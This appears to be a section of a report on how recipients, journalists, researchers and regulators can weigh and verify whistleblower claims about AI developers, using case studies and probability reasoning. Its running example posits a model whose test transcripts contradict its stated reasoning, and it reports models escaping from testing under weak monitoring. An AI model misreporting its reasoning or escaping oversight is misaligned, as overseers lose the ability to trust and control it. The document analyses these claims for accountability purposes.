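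On these numbers, an editor who ran the headline "Insider was right about cover-up" after the researcher's result would be wrong four times out of five. The researcher would have learned nothing about the managers, though the result would feel like a vindication because the behaviour is the strangest part of the story. A copy of the test log that proved the behaviour would also be evidence about the managers if one of them had written comments on it before the company sent the summary. If both had, the log would prove that they knew, and the probability of the whole claim would rise to 33%.

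Disproving any one part disproves the whole claim, but the other parts may still be true. If the final summary includes the finding, the company didn't conceal it from the state, but its model may still be giving false accounts of its reasoning. If an assessor records only "claim refuted", a colleague could overlook this possibility.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer if the assessor forgets that each estimate assumes the earlier parts of the claim are true. Managers may hear about only 20% of all test results, but they are much more likely to hear about an alarming one. Using 0.2 instead of 0.6 would reduce the probability of the whole claim to 3.3%. Splitting the claim too finely can also mislead. Ten parts with a probability of 80% each give a total of 11%, so an assessor can make almost any story look unlikely by dividing it into enough parts. It helps to estimate the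 whole claim directly as well, and to look for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

The 10% is also a rough figure. If the probability could reasonably be 0.3 to 0.7 for behaviour, 0.4 to 0.8 for knowledge and 0.2 to 0.5 for omission, the product ranges from 2.4% to 28%. The assessor should record this range beside the 10% so that nobody later mistakes it for a measurement.

### Whether past cases can supply the number

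The assessor could set a firmer starting probability if someone had counted how often such claims prove true. Two collections of cases look as if they might provide that count.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers in 15 industries and is meant to help governments design an office for AI whistleblowers. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American support group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020. For each case, they filled in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work, which typically took between 90 minutes and three hours. When they couldn't find an answer, they left the field blank and reported a range. For example, 15 of the whistleblowers had a postgraduate degree and the education of another five was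 unknown, so the share with such a degree is between 50% and 67%.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they accused, and at least 90% understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Between 20% and 33% had taken part in it. The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of the cases, and where Beri and Baker could find an end date, it had usually lasted about three years. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Half went first to somebody inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to somebody outside.

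At least 87% of the 30 seemed to have a moral motive, at least a third had a grudge as well or instead, and 27% had a financial motive. Organisations retaliated against 57% to 67% of them. Only four sought anonymity. Beri and Baker attribute this partly to their choice of famous cases, since a story with a named hero is more likely to become famous.

These findings describe whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. As Beri and Baker acknowledge, the sample includes only successful tips, because unsuccessful ones often never become public. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often tips succeed. For example, a list drawn from 1,000 claims might include one in ten of the true ones and none of the false ones. The list would have five entries if 5% of the claims were true, and 50 if 50% were. Every entry would be true in both cases, and a reader who didn't know the total number of claims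 couldn't tell which case applied.

The second collection comes from AIWI, which searched for all known whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. By March 2026 AIWI had published 22 that concerned AI safety or the leading AI developers. The whistleblower is named in six of these, including the cases of Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, and Shane Jones, who still worked at Microsoft and had warned that its image generator produced violent and harmful pictures. The other 16 are the anonymous disclosures on AI safety.

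AIWI's cases had to become public but didn't have to succeed, so the collection could include false claims. It can't show what share of claims are true, though, because it leaves out those that never became public, and many entries don't record whether anybody established that the claim was true. Each anonymous entry describes what happened, who the insiders were and what the story led to. Some also mention confirmation, such as the entries noting that Meta confirmed its chatbot policy and that METR, an outside evaluator, corroborated the story about OpenAI's shortened safety tests. Other entries don't show whether the claim was true. One covers an April 2025 report that Elon Musk's government cost-cutting team was using Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to scan federal employees' messages for hostility to Donald Trump. AIWI lists only the responses to that report, which were a senator's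 demand for assurances and a denial by the Environmental Protection Agency, whose managers had supposedly received the warning.

AIWI reports that all six named cases had an effect on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and a false accusation can also bring scrutiny. It asked the whistleblowers to review the entries but didn't ask the companies to corroborate anything. That is a reasonable way for a support organisation to present its cases, but the entries may omit a company's best reply.

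The collection also can't be used to rank companies by how much they conceal. AIWI's summary attributes six of the 16 anonymous cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI. Either way, there will be more stories about the companies that more reporters follow. Several entries, such as the one about half of xAI's founding team leaving, don't allege concealment.

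A third figure is biased in the opposite direction. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and that 47 whistleblowers received awards, or about one for every 530 tips. But the SEC pays awards only on large sanctions, so many true tips will have earned nothing. Awards are also often for tips from earlier years, and two repeat filers sent more than half of the fiscal 2024 tips. An assessor would start at 100% using the share of true claims in a list of successes and at 0.2% using awards per tip, and should use neither number for the running case.

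A recipient could produce a better figure from its own files by recording every claim part by part on the day it arrives and checking back later. Suppose that after three years it has 40 claims, of which 9 have proved true, 11 have proved false and 20 remain unsettled. If it uses a range, as Beri and Baker do, it would put the share of true claims between 22.5% (9/40) and 72.5% (29/40). The share among settled claims alone is 45% (9/20), but this will be too low if developers that are hiding something also make their records harder to get, because true claims will then be over-represented among the unsettled ones.

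### Seven AI cases

Individual cases can still help an assessor judge how far to trust a denial and how long the truth may take to come out. The India test is one such case. There are six others, and how much has been established varies among them.

In July 2024, insiders complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements restricted contact with regulators. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which cites the Washington Post, they also said that the agreements required workers to give up their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI pointed to its whistleblower policy and said it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Removing those terms was a real change, but a ban on criticising the company is different from a term that deters people from talking to a regulator.

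The Washington Post also reported in 2024 that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests to meet a launch date. In the Sun Journal's version of the story, a company spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners". An unnamed member of its preparedness team, which assesses dangerous capabilities, said that the evaluations took a single week. This person thought a week was sufficient but called the timing "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". The two sides seem to agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. Test logs won't settle that disagreement unless somebody first states how much testing would have been enough.

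In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. In a passage from the New Yorker's investigation that thezvi quotes, four people who worked on or closely with the team said that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. OpenAI disputes the related allegation that it kept its better hardware for profitable work. The two percentages may be shares of different totals. If the company's computing power had grown tenfold, 2% of the new total would equal 20% of the old. But OpenAI dissolved the team the next year, so growth probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, reportedly complained to the chief technology officer, who told him that the promise had never been realistic.

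In 2025, anonymous engineers at Meta alleged that the company had submitted a specially optimised version of its Llama 4 model to public benchmarks instead of the version it had released. AIWI's entry lists a fall of about 3.2% in Meta's share price and a reorganisation of its AI division, neither of which bears on whether the allegation was true. The entry gives no reply from Meta, but AIWI didn't contact the company, so this doesn't mean that Meta accepted the allegation. An outsider could check part of the allegation by running the released version on the same benchmarks. A much lower score would suggest that the versions differed. The outsider would still need to find out whether Meta had told the people reading the results.

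The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The reporters saw the messages, which is good evidence that the employees gave the warnings. Executives reportedly told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. But a warning about weak monitoring doesn't tell executives about any particular incident, so the emails support a claim of negligence more than a claim of concealment.

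The other 2026 case concerns late disclosure. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece with two co-authors, lists incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site, US government websites and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. According to Koch, it also kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. In response, Altman conceded that "We have not been as fast as we would have liked", but he didn't say when the company learned of each incident. Koch founded AIWI and is arguing for outside oversight, so a reader should check his choice of incidents against the original reports.

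| Allegation | First denial or reply | What settled it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft released GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing (June 2024) | Microsoft denied that the India tests used GPT-4 | Microsoft confirmed the model; accounts differ on who at OpenAI knew | Up to 22 months |
| OpenAI's agreements deterred staff from going to regulators (July 2024) | OpenAI said that its policy protected such disclosures | The contracts' wording could settle it; OpenAI's removal of other terms did not | Open in the 2024 coverage |
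| OpenAI rushed safety tests (2024) | OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners" | A staff member confirmed the one-week schedule, but not that it was too short | Open on the main point |
| OpenAI gave a safety team 1% to 2% of its computing power after promising 20% (April 2026) | OpenAI disputed that it had kept better hardware for profitable work | Allocation records could settle it | Open nearly three years after the promise |
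| Meta submitted a special version of Llama 4 to benchmarks (May 2025) | None in AIWI's entry | Nothing in AIWI's entry | Open in AIWI's entry |
| OpenAI executives ignored security warnings (September 2026) | OpenAI said that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems | Emails that reporters saw settled that employees gave the warnings, but not why executives acted as they did | Months from the warnings to the story |
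| OpenAI disclosed incidents late (2026) | Altman said that OpenAI had been slower than it would have liked | Hugging Face and outside investigators exposed incidents; what OpenAI knew earlier is open | Weeks for at least one incident |

Microsoft is the only company in the table that later reversed a flat denial. This shows that a specific denial from a large company can be wrong, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens. OpenAI's replies are harder to classify because several address a slightly different claim from the one the accuser made. An assessor can catch this by comparing the company's reply with each part of the claim and marking the parts it doesn't address.

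No claim in the table has been shown to be false, but that doesn't mean false claims are rare. Collections made by supporters of whistleblowers are unlikely to include them, and reporters usually drop a story when their checks disprove the tip. The table is also weighted towards OpenAI, and some of the disputes in it may never be resolved. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI had just fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The three denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and Koch wrote that the company had repeated its accusation without further evidence.

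The cases give no reason to change the running case's starting probability of 10%, but they do suggest that the assessor shouldn't lower it much just because time passes without confirmation. For example, if one true claim in ten gets public confirmation within two months and no false claim ever does, two months without confirmation have a likelihood ratio of 0.9. The probability then falls from 10% to 9.1%.

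## Dividing the checking among recipients, journalists, researchers and regulators

No single assessor can check all four parts of the running case. Even the attorney general, who can demand the company's messages, may need someone else to explain what a transcript shows. The assessors therefore have to divide the work, and each has to rely on the others' findings without being able to inspect them fully.

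### Who should check what

| Part of the case | Who should lead | What they check | What they could tell the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insider's identity and documents | A lawyer or support organisation, and a reporter if the insider agrees | Whether the insider held the job and could open the test log | That the source was in a position to know, without a name |
| Behaviour | Researchers | Whether the 12 transcripts really contradict the model's written reasoning | How they read the transcripts, and which further tests would settle doubts |
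| Knowledge and omission | The attorney general | Who read the transcripts and when, and why the final summary leaves them out | Usually nothing until the office sues or closes the case |
| Duty | The insider's lawyer and the attorney general | Whether SB 53 required the company to include the finding | Their reading of the law |

Researchers have the most awkward job because they can't run an outside test on an unreleased model. They can judge the transcripts only if someone may lawfully share them. The simplest route is for the attorney general's office to demand the log and hire researchers to read it. The insider's lawyer could also hire a researcher, but the trade-secret immunity names officials and lawyers, not their consultants, so the lawyer should first settle whether it covers that disclosure.

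Researchers can test the company's released models for the alleged behaviour. They can also tell investigators which records to ask for. For example, the software version and raw output of each test would show whether a fault had paired answers with the wrong reasoning.

If the insider is willing to go to the attorney general, the attorney general should demand the log before a reporter asks the company for comment. Asking for comment first would give managers time to prepare, and perhaps to delete records.

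### What they may tell one another

A reporter who has promised a source anonymity can't give the source's name to an investigator, but can ask the source to contact the investigator's office through a lawyer.

Legal privilege protects confidential conversations between the insider and the lawyer, and it belongs to the insider. If the insider forwards the lawyer's memo to a reporter, a court may decide that the memo is no longer privileged, and the company could then demand it in a lawsuit. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the insider can describe an event to others without repeating legal advice. Trade-secret law may still restrict what the insider says about the event, and a general description of the model's behaviour carries less risk than a transcript.

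Once a regulator opens an inquiry, it mostly receives information rather than sharing it. The SEC investigates in private, and federal law limits when it can reveal information that could identify a whistleblower. A state investigator who obtains a company's papers by subpoena generally can't pass them to a newspaper either. A reporter who gives the attorney general's office a good lead may hear nothing for a year, but the silence doesn't mean the lead was bad.

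Assessors can often get around these limits by passing on questions instead of material. For example, they can suggest that an investigator ask for every comment made on a particular test log before the date of the summary. The investigator then knows what to look for, and if 60 employees could open the log, the request doesn't identify the source.

### Relying on evidence that somebody else holds

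The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people can have good reasons to believe something without holding the evidence for it. They need good reasons to believe that somebody else holds it. He gave the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in it. He then described a chain of five people, which fits the running case closely:

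- A researcher knows that the transcripts show the model giving false accounts.
- An investigator knows that two managers read the transcripts and chose to leave them out of the summary.
- A lawyer relies on the researcher, and knows that if the researcher is right, SB 53 required the company to include the finding.
- An official relies on the investigator and the lawyer, and knows that their findings together amount to concealment.
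- An editor relies on the official.

Nobody in this chain holds all the evidence. In Hardwig's terms, either the official and the editor know of the concealment "vicariously", or only the group as a whole knows of it. Either way, the editor would do better to attribute the finding of concealment to the attorney general's office than to present it as the newspaper's own.

A conclusion that depends on every check being right is also less reliable than any single check. If the researcher, the investigator and the lawyer each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

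Hardwig adds that the case for a claim is no stronger after a second person learns that the first has evidence. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on one another but rejects Hardwig's view that a person who relies on an expert has no evidence. Almassi seems right about the editor under Bayes' rule, since a careful official's report is more probable if the claim is true. But Hardwig's warning still holds for the group, because once the assessors have counted the transcripts as evidence, the editor's belief in them adds nothing to the case.

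Hardwig says a layperson can refuse to defer to an expert who may be lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test the argument itself. An editor who distrusts one researcher's interpretation of the transcripts should therefore ask another researcher to interpret them, if the law allows it.

### Following more than one lead

Several assessors who could do the same job may all choose the same lead. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a story about chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. All of them consider X-ray photographs more promising than model-building, so they all use photographs. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

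Kitcher supposes that n people working on method i succeed with probability p_i(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p_i is the highest chance the method can offer and k measures how quickly extra people help. If N people divide between two methods, and at most one method can succeed, the group's chance of success is:

p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

The chance is highest when one more person would add as much to either method, which gives:

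n = [kN + ln(p₁/p₂)] / 2k

Suppose that ten reporters want to learn what the managers knew. They can look for a witness (p₁ = 0.5) or a document (p₂ = 0.3), with k = 0.3. If all ten look for a witness, their chance of success is about 48%. The formula gives n = 5.9, or about six reporters looking for a witness. If the other four look for a document, the chance rises to 63%.

No editor-in-chief directs reporters from rival newspapers, but Kitcher shows that ambition can partly replace such direction. If each reporter wants the scoop, and everyone on the successful lead is equally likely to get it, a lead becomes less attractive as more reporters pursue it. With these numbers, the reporters settle with seven on one lead and three on the other, because nobody then gains by switching. The group's chance of success is then 62%. Unlike Kitcher's chemists, though, rival reporters can spoil each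 other's evidence by questioning the same witness.

### Whether assessors should share less

Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, found that groups whose members share less can be more likely to reach the truth. He imagines four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who think it is probably better test it. The new treatment is better, but by chance both tests go slightly against it. When all four researchers hear both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, so nobody tests the treatment again or discovers the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to 56% and she would have run another test.

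Zollman then simulated larger groups 10,000 times each. Groups arranged in a ring, where each member saw only two neighbours' results, found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. In the running case, a reporter and a caseworker would make the equivalent mistake if they each made one discouraging phone call, compared notes and dropped a true claim.

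*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. The original treatments had success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than 2% when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment, while the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

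Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sharing less helps only when a small group has little data and the options are hard to tell apart. They had gone further in their 2016 preprint, where they called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation". In a later survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that the benefit of diverse behaviour depends on how difficult the problem is.

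A claim of concealment may well be a difficult problem in this sense. Assessors are few and have little evidence, and an honest omission can leave almost the same traces as a deliberate one. Even so, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies than ignoring good data, such as having a stubborn person keep investigating or setting a standard for how much evidence the group needs before it decides. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) also treats reduced contact as only one of several ways to avoid settling on a bad theory too soon.

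Talking to each other can also help assessors when someone is trying to mislead them. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some members are biased and only try to win the others over, and connected groups do better. A company with something to hide might tell a reporter that the tests never took place and tell the attorney general that they were routine. Neither would notice the contradiction unless they compared what the company had told them.

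### Judging separately, then pooling

Assessors can get much of the benefit of independence by keeping their first judgements separate for a short time. Suppose that three assessors each judge a claim correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever two or three of them are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three assessors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If all three rely on the same file and err together whenever it misleads them, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as one assessor alone.

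Agreement among assessors is much weaker evidence if they all relied on the same file. Suppose that each assessor is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. If three independent assessors all believe the claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.343/0.027, or about 12.7, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 10% to 59%. If they all relied on one file and so were right or wrong together, the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and the probability rises only to 21%.

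The separation should be temporary. Zollman (2009) notes that showing scientists only part of the evidence preserves their different starting views, which keeps them exploring. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, a 2026 paper on groups of AI models, reports that earlier research found such diversity helpful if the group drops it after reaching consensus, but harmful if someone keeps imposing it.

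Before discussing the claim with the others, each assessor should write down a probability for each part of it, the evidence for that probability and the finding that would change it most. If the assessors also exchange cryptographic hashes of their notes at this stage, they can keep the notes private and, when they later share them, prove that nobody revised a first judgement after hearing the others.

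Next they should pool their evidence as far as the law and their promises allow, because sharing only their conclusions is a poor substitute. Suppose two assessors both start at 10%. One has a witness with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the other has a document with a ratio of 2, so separately they reach 25% and 18%. If they average these figures, they get about 22%. But if the witness and the document are independent, the ratios multiply to 6 and the probability should be 40%. If the witness only knows what the document says, the probability should be much closer to what each assessor reached alone. They can't tell which case applies until they describe their evidence to each other.

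Repeated averaging makes this worse. Zollman explains that people who keep adjusting their opinions towards those of their neighbours count the same opinion many times and give the most weight to whoever has the most connections. A support organisation that speaks to everybody could dominate the result without having the best evidence.

An assessor who can't share a document may still be able to say how strongly it favours one explanation over another. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a case in which sharing that judgement changed the outcome. Sixteen observers had to choose between two historical theories of burning. Both predicted that burning would take up gas, but the phlogiston theory predicted that the burnt solid would lose mass, while the oxygen theory predicted that it would gain mass.

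In a simulation of the dispute between the phlogiston and oxygen theories, eight observers measured the gas and eight measured the mass, which had increased. When the observers shared only their beliefs about what each theory predicted, the gas group came to favour phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. None of the simulated observers lied, so the simulation is a better guide to dealing with fellow assessors than with the company.

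Researchers in the running case resemble the gas group, because the transcripts would look the same whether the managers hid them or honestly thought them trivial. Even if the attorney general's office could say only that the managers' messages strongly favoured one explanation, the researchers would learn something they could not learn from the transcripts.

Finally, the assessors should agree on a list of open questions, with a name and a date beside each. They should start with the question that could settle the most for the least effort. In the running case, that question is whether the final summary mentions the finding, because the claim of concealment fails if it does. The state already holds the summary, so the attorney general's office may be able to get it from the Office of Emergency Services without alerting the company.

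### How joint work goes wrong

If a caseworker, a reporter and an investigator all interview the insider's colleague, each may accidentally supply details that the colleague later repeats as memories. For example, the reporter might ask whether the managers met on the Tuesday, and a month later the colleague sincerely tells the investigator that they did. In the earlier example, a matching account from a second employee had a likelihood ratio of 8. If the reporter's question leads the second employee to give a matching account 60% of the time when the claim is true and 30% when it is false, the ratio is only 2. The company's lawyers could also use small differences between the three interviews to attack the colleague's credibility.

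One person should do the first full interview, ask open questions and keep a word-for-word record. If the colleague may have to testify, the interviewer should usually be the investigator. Anyone who speaks to the colleague later should first ask whom they have already talked to and what those people told them.

The opposite failure is that everybody waits. A reporter may wait for an official inquiry to write about, the attorney general for firmer evidence, and the researchers for access. Zollman describes exploration as a public good, because the person who explores bears the burden and everybody benefits, so people may do too little of it. If three bodies each have an independent 50% chance of making a particular check, there is a 12.5% chance that nobody makes it. If each body's chance falls to 30% because it relies on the others, that figure rises to 34%. The dates on the list of open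 questions help, provided that somebody else takes over a question when its date has passed.

Assessors can also mistake each other's suspicions for confirmation. Zollman illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose that you are fourth, you draw two blue marbles and one red, and the first three people have all said "red". The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your draw. The second may have drawn the same as you and followed the first, and the third would have said "red" whatever they had drawn. You say "red" too, as does everyone after you, and the whole group may be wrong even though each person has reasoned sensibly.

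In the running case, a reporter might write that a support organisation is "concerned". The attorney general's office might open an inquiry because of the article, and the support organisation might then cite the inquiry as proof that its concern was justified. The three bodies would seem to agree, although only the insider has seen any evidence. An assessor who cites another body should say what that body did, such as reading the transcripts or opening a file. If the body only reacted to a report that the assessor has already counted, its reaction has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

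### Frances Haugen's disclosures

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, gave evidence from the same documents to the SEC, Congress and journalists. She had copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before she left the company that May. Her lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit legal group, filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, alleging that Facebook had misled investors about problems its own research had found. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories from the documents in September. Haugen revealed her name on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. A consortium of 17 American news organisations obtained redacted copies of the documents her lawyers had given to Congress and published its stories later that month.

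The arrangement let each body do what it was best placed to do. The SEC could examine Facebook's statements to investors, senators could question its executives in public, and the consortium had enough reporters to read far more of the material than one newspaper could. Going through lawyers to the SEC and Congress also gave Haugen firmer legal protection than going only to the press would have. Facebook accused reporters of misrepresenting the documents but didn't claim they were forged, so the argument soon moved on to what the documents meant.

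Coordination also exposed the news organisations to criticism from Facebook. Before the consortium published, the company's head of communications complained that they had accepted conditions and a schedule in return for the documents. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, later told investors that the coverage was a coordinated effort to give a false picture of the company. The complaint about coordination had no bearing on whether the stories were true, but readers did have reason to be careful, because all 17 news organisations were reporting on one collection that one person had chosen. Their agreement about its contents therefore did not amount to 17 separate confirmations.

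The documents also contained stronger evidence of what Facebook's researchers had found than of what its executives had decided. Facebook pointed out that Haugen had never attended a decision-making meeting with its most senior executives. It was up to bodies with legal powers to establish what those executives knew, and they took much longer than the journalists. A group of state attorneys general announced an investigation in November 2021, and dozens of states sued the company, by then called Meta, in October 2023. At that point, no SEC case based on Haugen's complaints had become public.

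## Checking documents, identities and the independence of sources

In a hoax posted to Reddit on 2 January 2026, an anonymous user who claimed to be a software engineer accused a large food delivery company of cheating its customers and drivers. The worst allegation was that the company gave each driver a "desperation score" and kept well-paid orders from anyone who would accept bad ones. The post received more than 87,000 upvotes, and a screenshot drew more than 36 million views on X, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026). The user sent reporters an employee badge and an internal paper, both made with AI. Anyone who receives a leaked document about an AI developer can learn from how the reporters found out that the badge and paper were fake.

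### How reporters exposed the hoax

*Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how Casey Newton, the founder of Platformer, messaged the user and got a reply nine minutes later. Newton said he would try to protect the source's anonymity but needed to verify who they were, and the user sent a picture of an Uber Eats badge with the personal details covered. The next morning the user sent an 18-page paper, dated October 2024 and marked "Confidential" on every page, that appeared to come from a research group at Uber. Most of it described the AI system behind the desperation score, with charts and formulas. Newton admits that it fooled him at first, because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

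He had several warning signs before he ran any technical check:

- The user often misspelled words in the chat, although the Reddit post was fluent.
- The paper supported every allegation in the post, even those that had nothing to do with the scoring system.
- The allegations grew wilder towards the end of the paper, which included a proposal to listen for crying through drivers' phones.
- The user said that other reporters had the paper too, and asked when Newton would publish.
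- When Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could help explain the paper, the user answered "Not really".

Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's chatbot Gemini, which can detect SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google puts in images its AI produces. Gemini replied that Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user said goodbye and deleted their Signal account a few hours later. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company read the paper and found mistakes. He said companies run experiments and describe the results in narrowly focused documents, and don't put sinister plans in writing.

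Some of these signs are weak on their own, because honest sources are often frightened and some use a chatbot to polish or disguise their writing. The engineer's last point is risky as a general rule, because companies do sometimes write down things that look terrible. Meta, for example, confirmed that its document about chatbots and children was real. The user's failure to suggest even one colleague was a better sign, since a real engineer would normally know somebody who could explain the system.

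The Verge investigated the same user. According to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*, which quotes its report, The Verge ran the post through eight AI tools. Five classified it as probably AI-written, two classified it as human-written, and ChatGPT's result was inconclusive. Even a unanimous result wouldn't have shown whether the story was true. Checking the badge was more useful. Uber told The Verge that Uber Eats badges don't exist. Uber had an interest in saying so, but any employee who owned such a badge could have exposed a lie.

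The watermark was good evidence, but Google's tools may also mark a real photograph that somebody has edited with them. If Gemini had found no watermark, that would have proved very little, because the user could have chosen an image generator that doesn't add one. Newton could safely give Gemini the badge because the dispute was about Uber, but it would not have been safe to give it a document accusing Google, Gemini's developer.

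### What cheap forgery does to a document's weight

Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found such a paper highly credible, largely because it would have taken so long to produce. A forger can now generate the paper in minutes and the badge in seconds. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, expects documents to become much harder for lawyers, police and journalists to verify.

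An assessor can represent this change with a likelihood ratio. Suppose that in the running case a reporter receives an email in which one of the two managers appears to ask a colleague to keep the transcripts out of the state's summary. The assessor thinks that such an email would turn up 40% of the time if the claim is true. If the claim is false, it would turn up 10% of the time, either because somebody had forged it or because a real email meant something else. From the starting probability of 10%:

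*odds = 1/9 × 0.4/0.1 = 4/9, a probability of 31%*

If cheap forgery raises the second figure to 0.3:

*odds = 1/9 × 0.4/0.3 = 0.148, a probability of 13%*

Both calculations involve the same email and assume that real leaks are equally common, but an insider who sends a real email becomes harder to tell apart from people who send fakes. Checking the email can restore most of its weight as evidence. If a real email would nearly always pass the checks, and the checks catch enough forgeries to bring the second figure back to 0.1, the probability returns to 31%. The second figure can't fall to zero because a real email may still have an innocent meaning.

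### Six checks on a document

| Check | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The source has, or had, a job with access to the material | Whether the source is honest |
| Provenance | The document could have travelled from its author to the assessor in the way the source describes | Whether everyone on that route is honest |
| File data | The recorded dates, author and software fit the source's story | Whether somebody has edited those records |
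| Email signature | The company's mail system sent the message, and nobody has since changed the signed parts | Who typed the message, and whether its contents are true |
| Internal detail | The author knew things that outsiders didn't | Whether an insider forged or altered the document |
| Second route | Somebody else holds the same document and didn't get it from the first source | What the document means, and what other documents would add |

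**Identity.** A picture of a badge is now weak evidence of employment. A lawyer or caseworker can meet the source, compare their identity papers with an employment contract, and tell the other assessors only that this person holds the job. Someone could forge the contract too, but they would have to present it in person. A source who refuses to give a reporter their name may well be honest, but one who also refuses to see a lawyer and can't suggest anyone else to talk to deserves more suspicion.

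The assessor should ask who wrote the document, how the source got it, who else has it, and whether this copy is the original file, an export or a screenshot. Newton recalls a 2004 story on the American programme *60 Minutes* about George W. Bush's time in the Texas Air National Guard, which relied on forged documents. The man who supplied them later admitted misleading the broadcaster, CBS, about where they came from. CBS might have discovered the problem before the broadcast if it had insisted on speaking to the person who supposedly gave them to him.

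If a paper is dated October 2024 but its file metadata shows January 2026, somebody may have forged it then. But the source may also have exported or redacted it then, so the assessor should ask before drawing a conclusion. This check doesn't work on copies stripped of identifying details, so an expert will have to examine the original while the lawyer keeps hold of it.

**Email signatures.** Many mail systems sign outgoing messages using DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The sender's server uses a private key to sign the message's text and selected headers, which usually include the sender, date and subject. The company publishes the matching public key in its domain name records. Anyone with the complete original email can use that key to test the signature, and the test fails if anyone has changed the signed text.

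DKIM would be a strong check on the manager's email, but it may not be available. Screenshots, printouts and most workplace chat messages have no signature to test, and some companies don't sign internal mail. If the company has changed keys since the email was sent, the public key may no longer be in the directory. A failed test doesn't prove forgery, because mailing lists and forwarding systems often alter genuine messages. Even if the test succeeds, somebody else could have sent the email from the manager's account. The full headers may identify the recipient, so the lawyer should arrange this test as well.

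**Internal detail.** Forgers can fill a document with details that anybody could look up. The hoax paper mentioned "Greyballing", apparently a reference to a tool that Uber once used to hide from regulators, which the press had exposed long before. The assessor should look for details that are private and checkable, such as how the developer numbers its test runs. A reporter can ask a former employee how the numbering works without showing them the email or revealing why it matters. If the answer differs from the email, the reporter should check when the person left, because the company may have changed its system.

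Investigators can also check a leaked email against the company's own records. In the running case, the attorney general could demand all the manager's messages about the summary without mentioning the leaked email. If the company's records contain the email, an outsider almost certainly didn't forge it. If they don't, the email may be fake or somebody may have deleted it, so investigators would need to check the recipient's mailbox and the backups.

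The second copy has to come from somewhere other than the first source. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes Alex Schultz of the newsletter Hard Reset as saying that the Reddit user sent the fake paper to several journalists. If those journalists had compared their copies and found them identical, they would have learned only that one person had sent them all.

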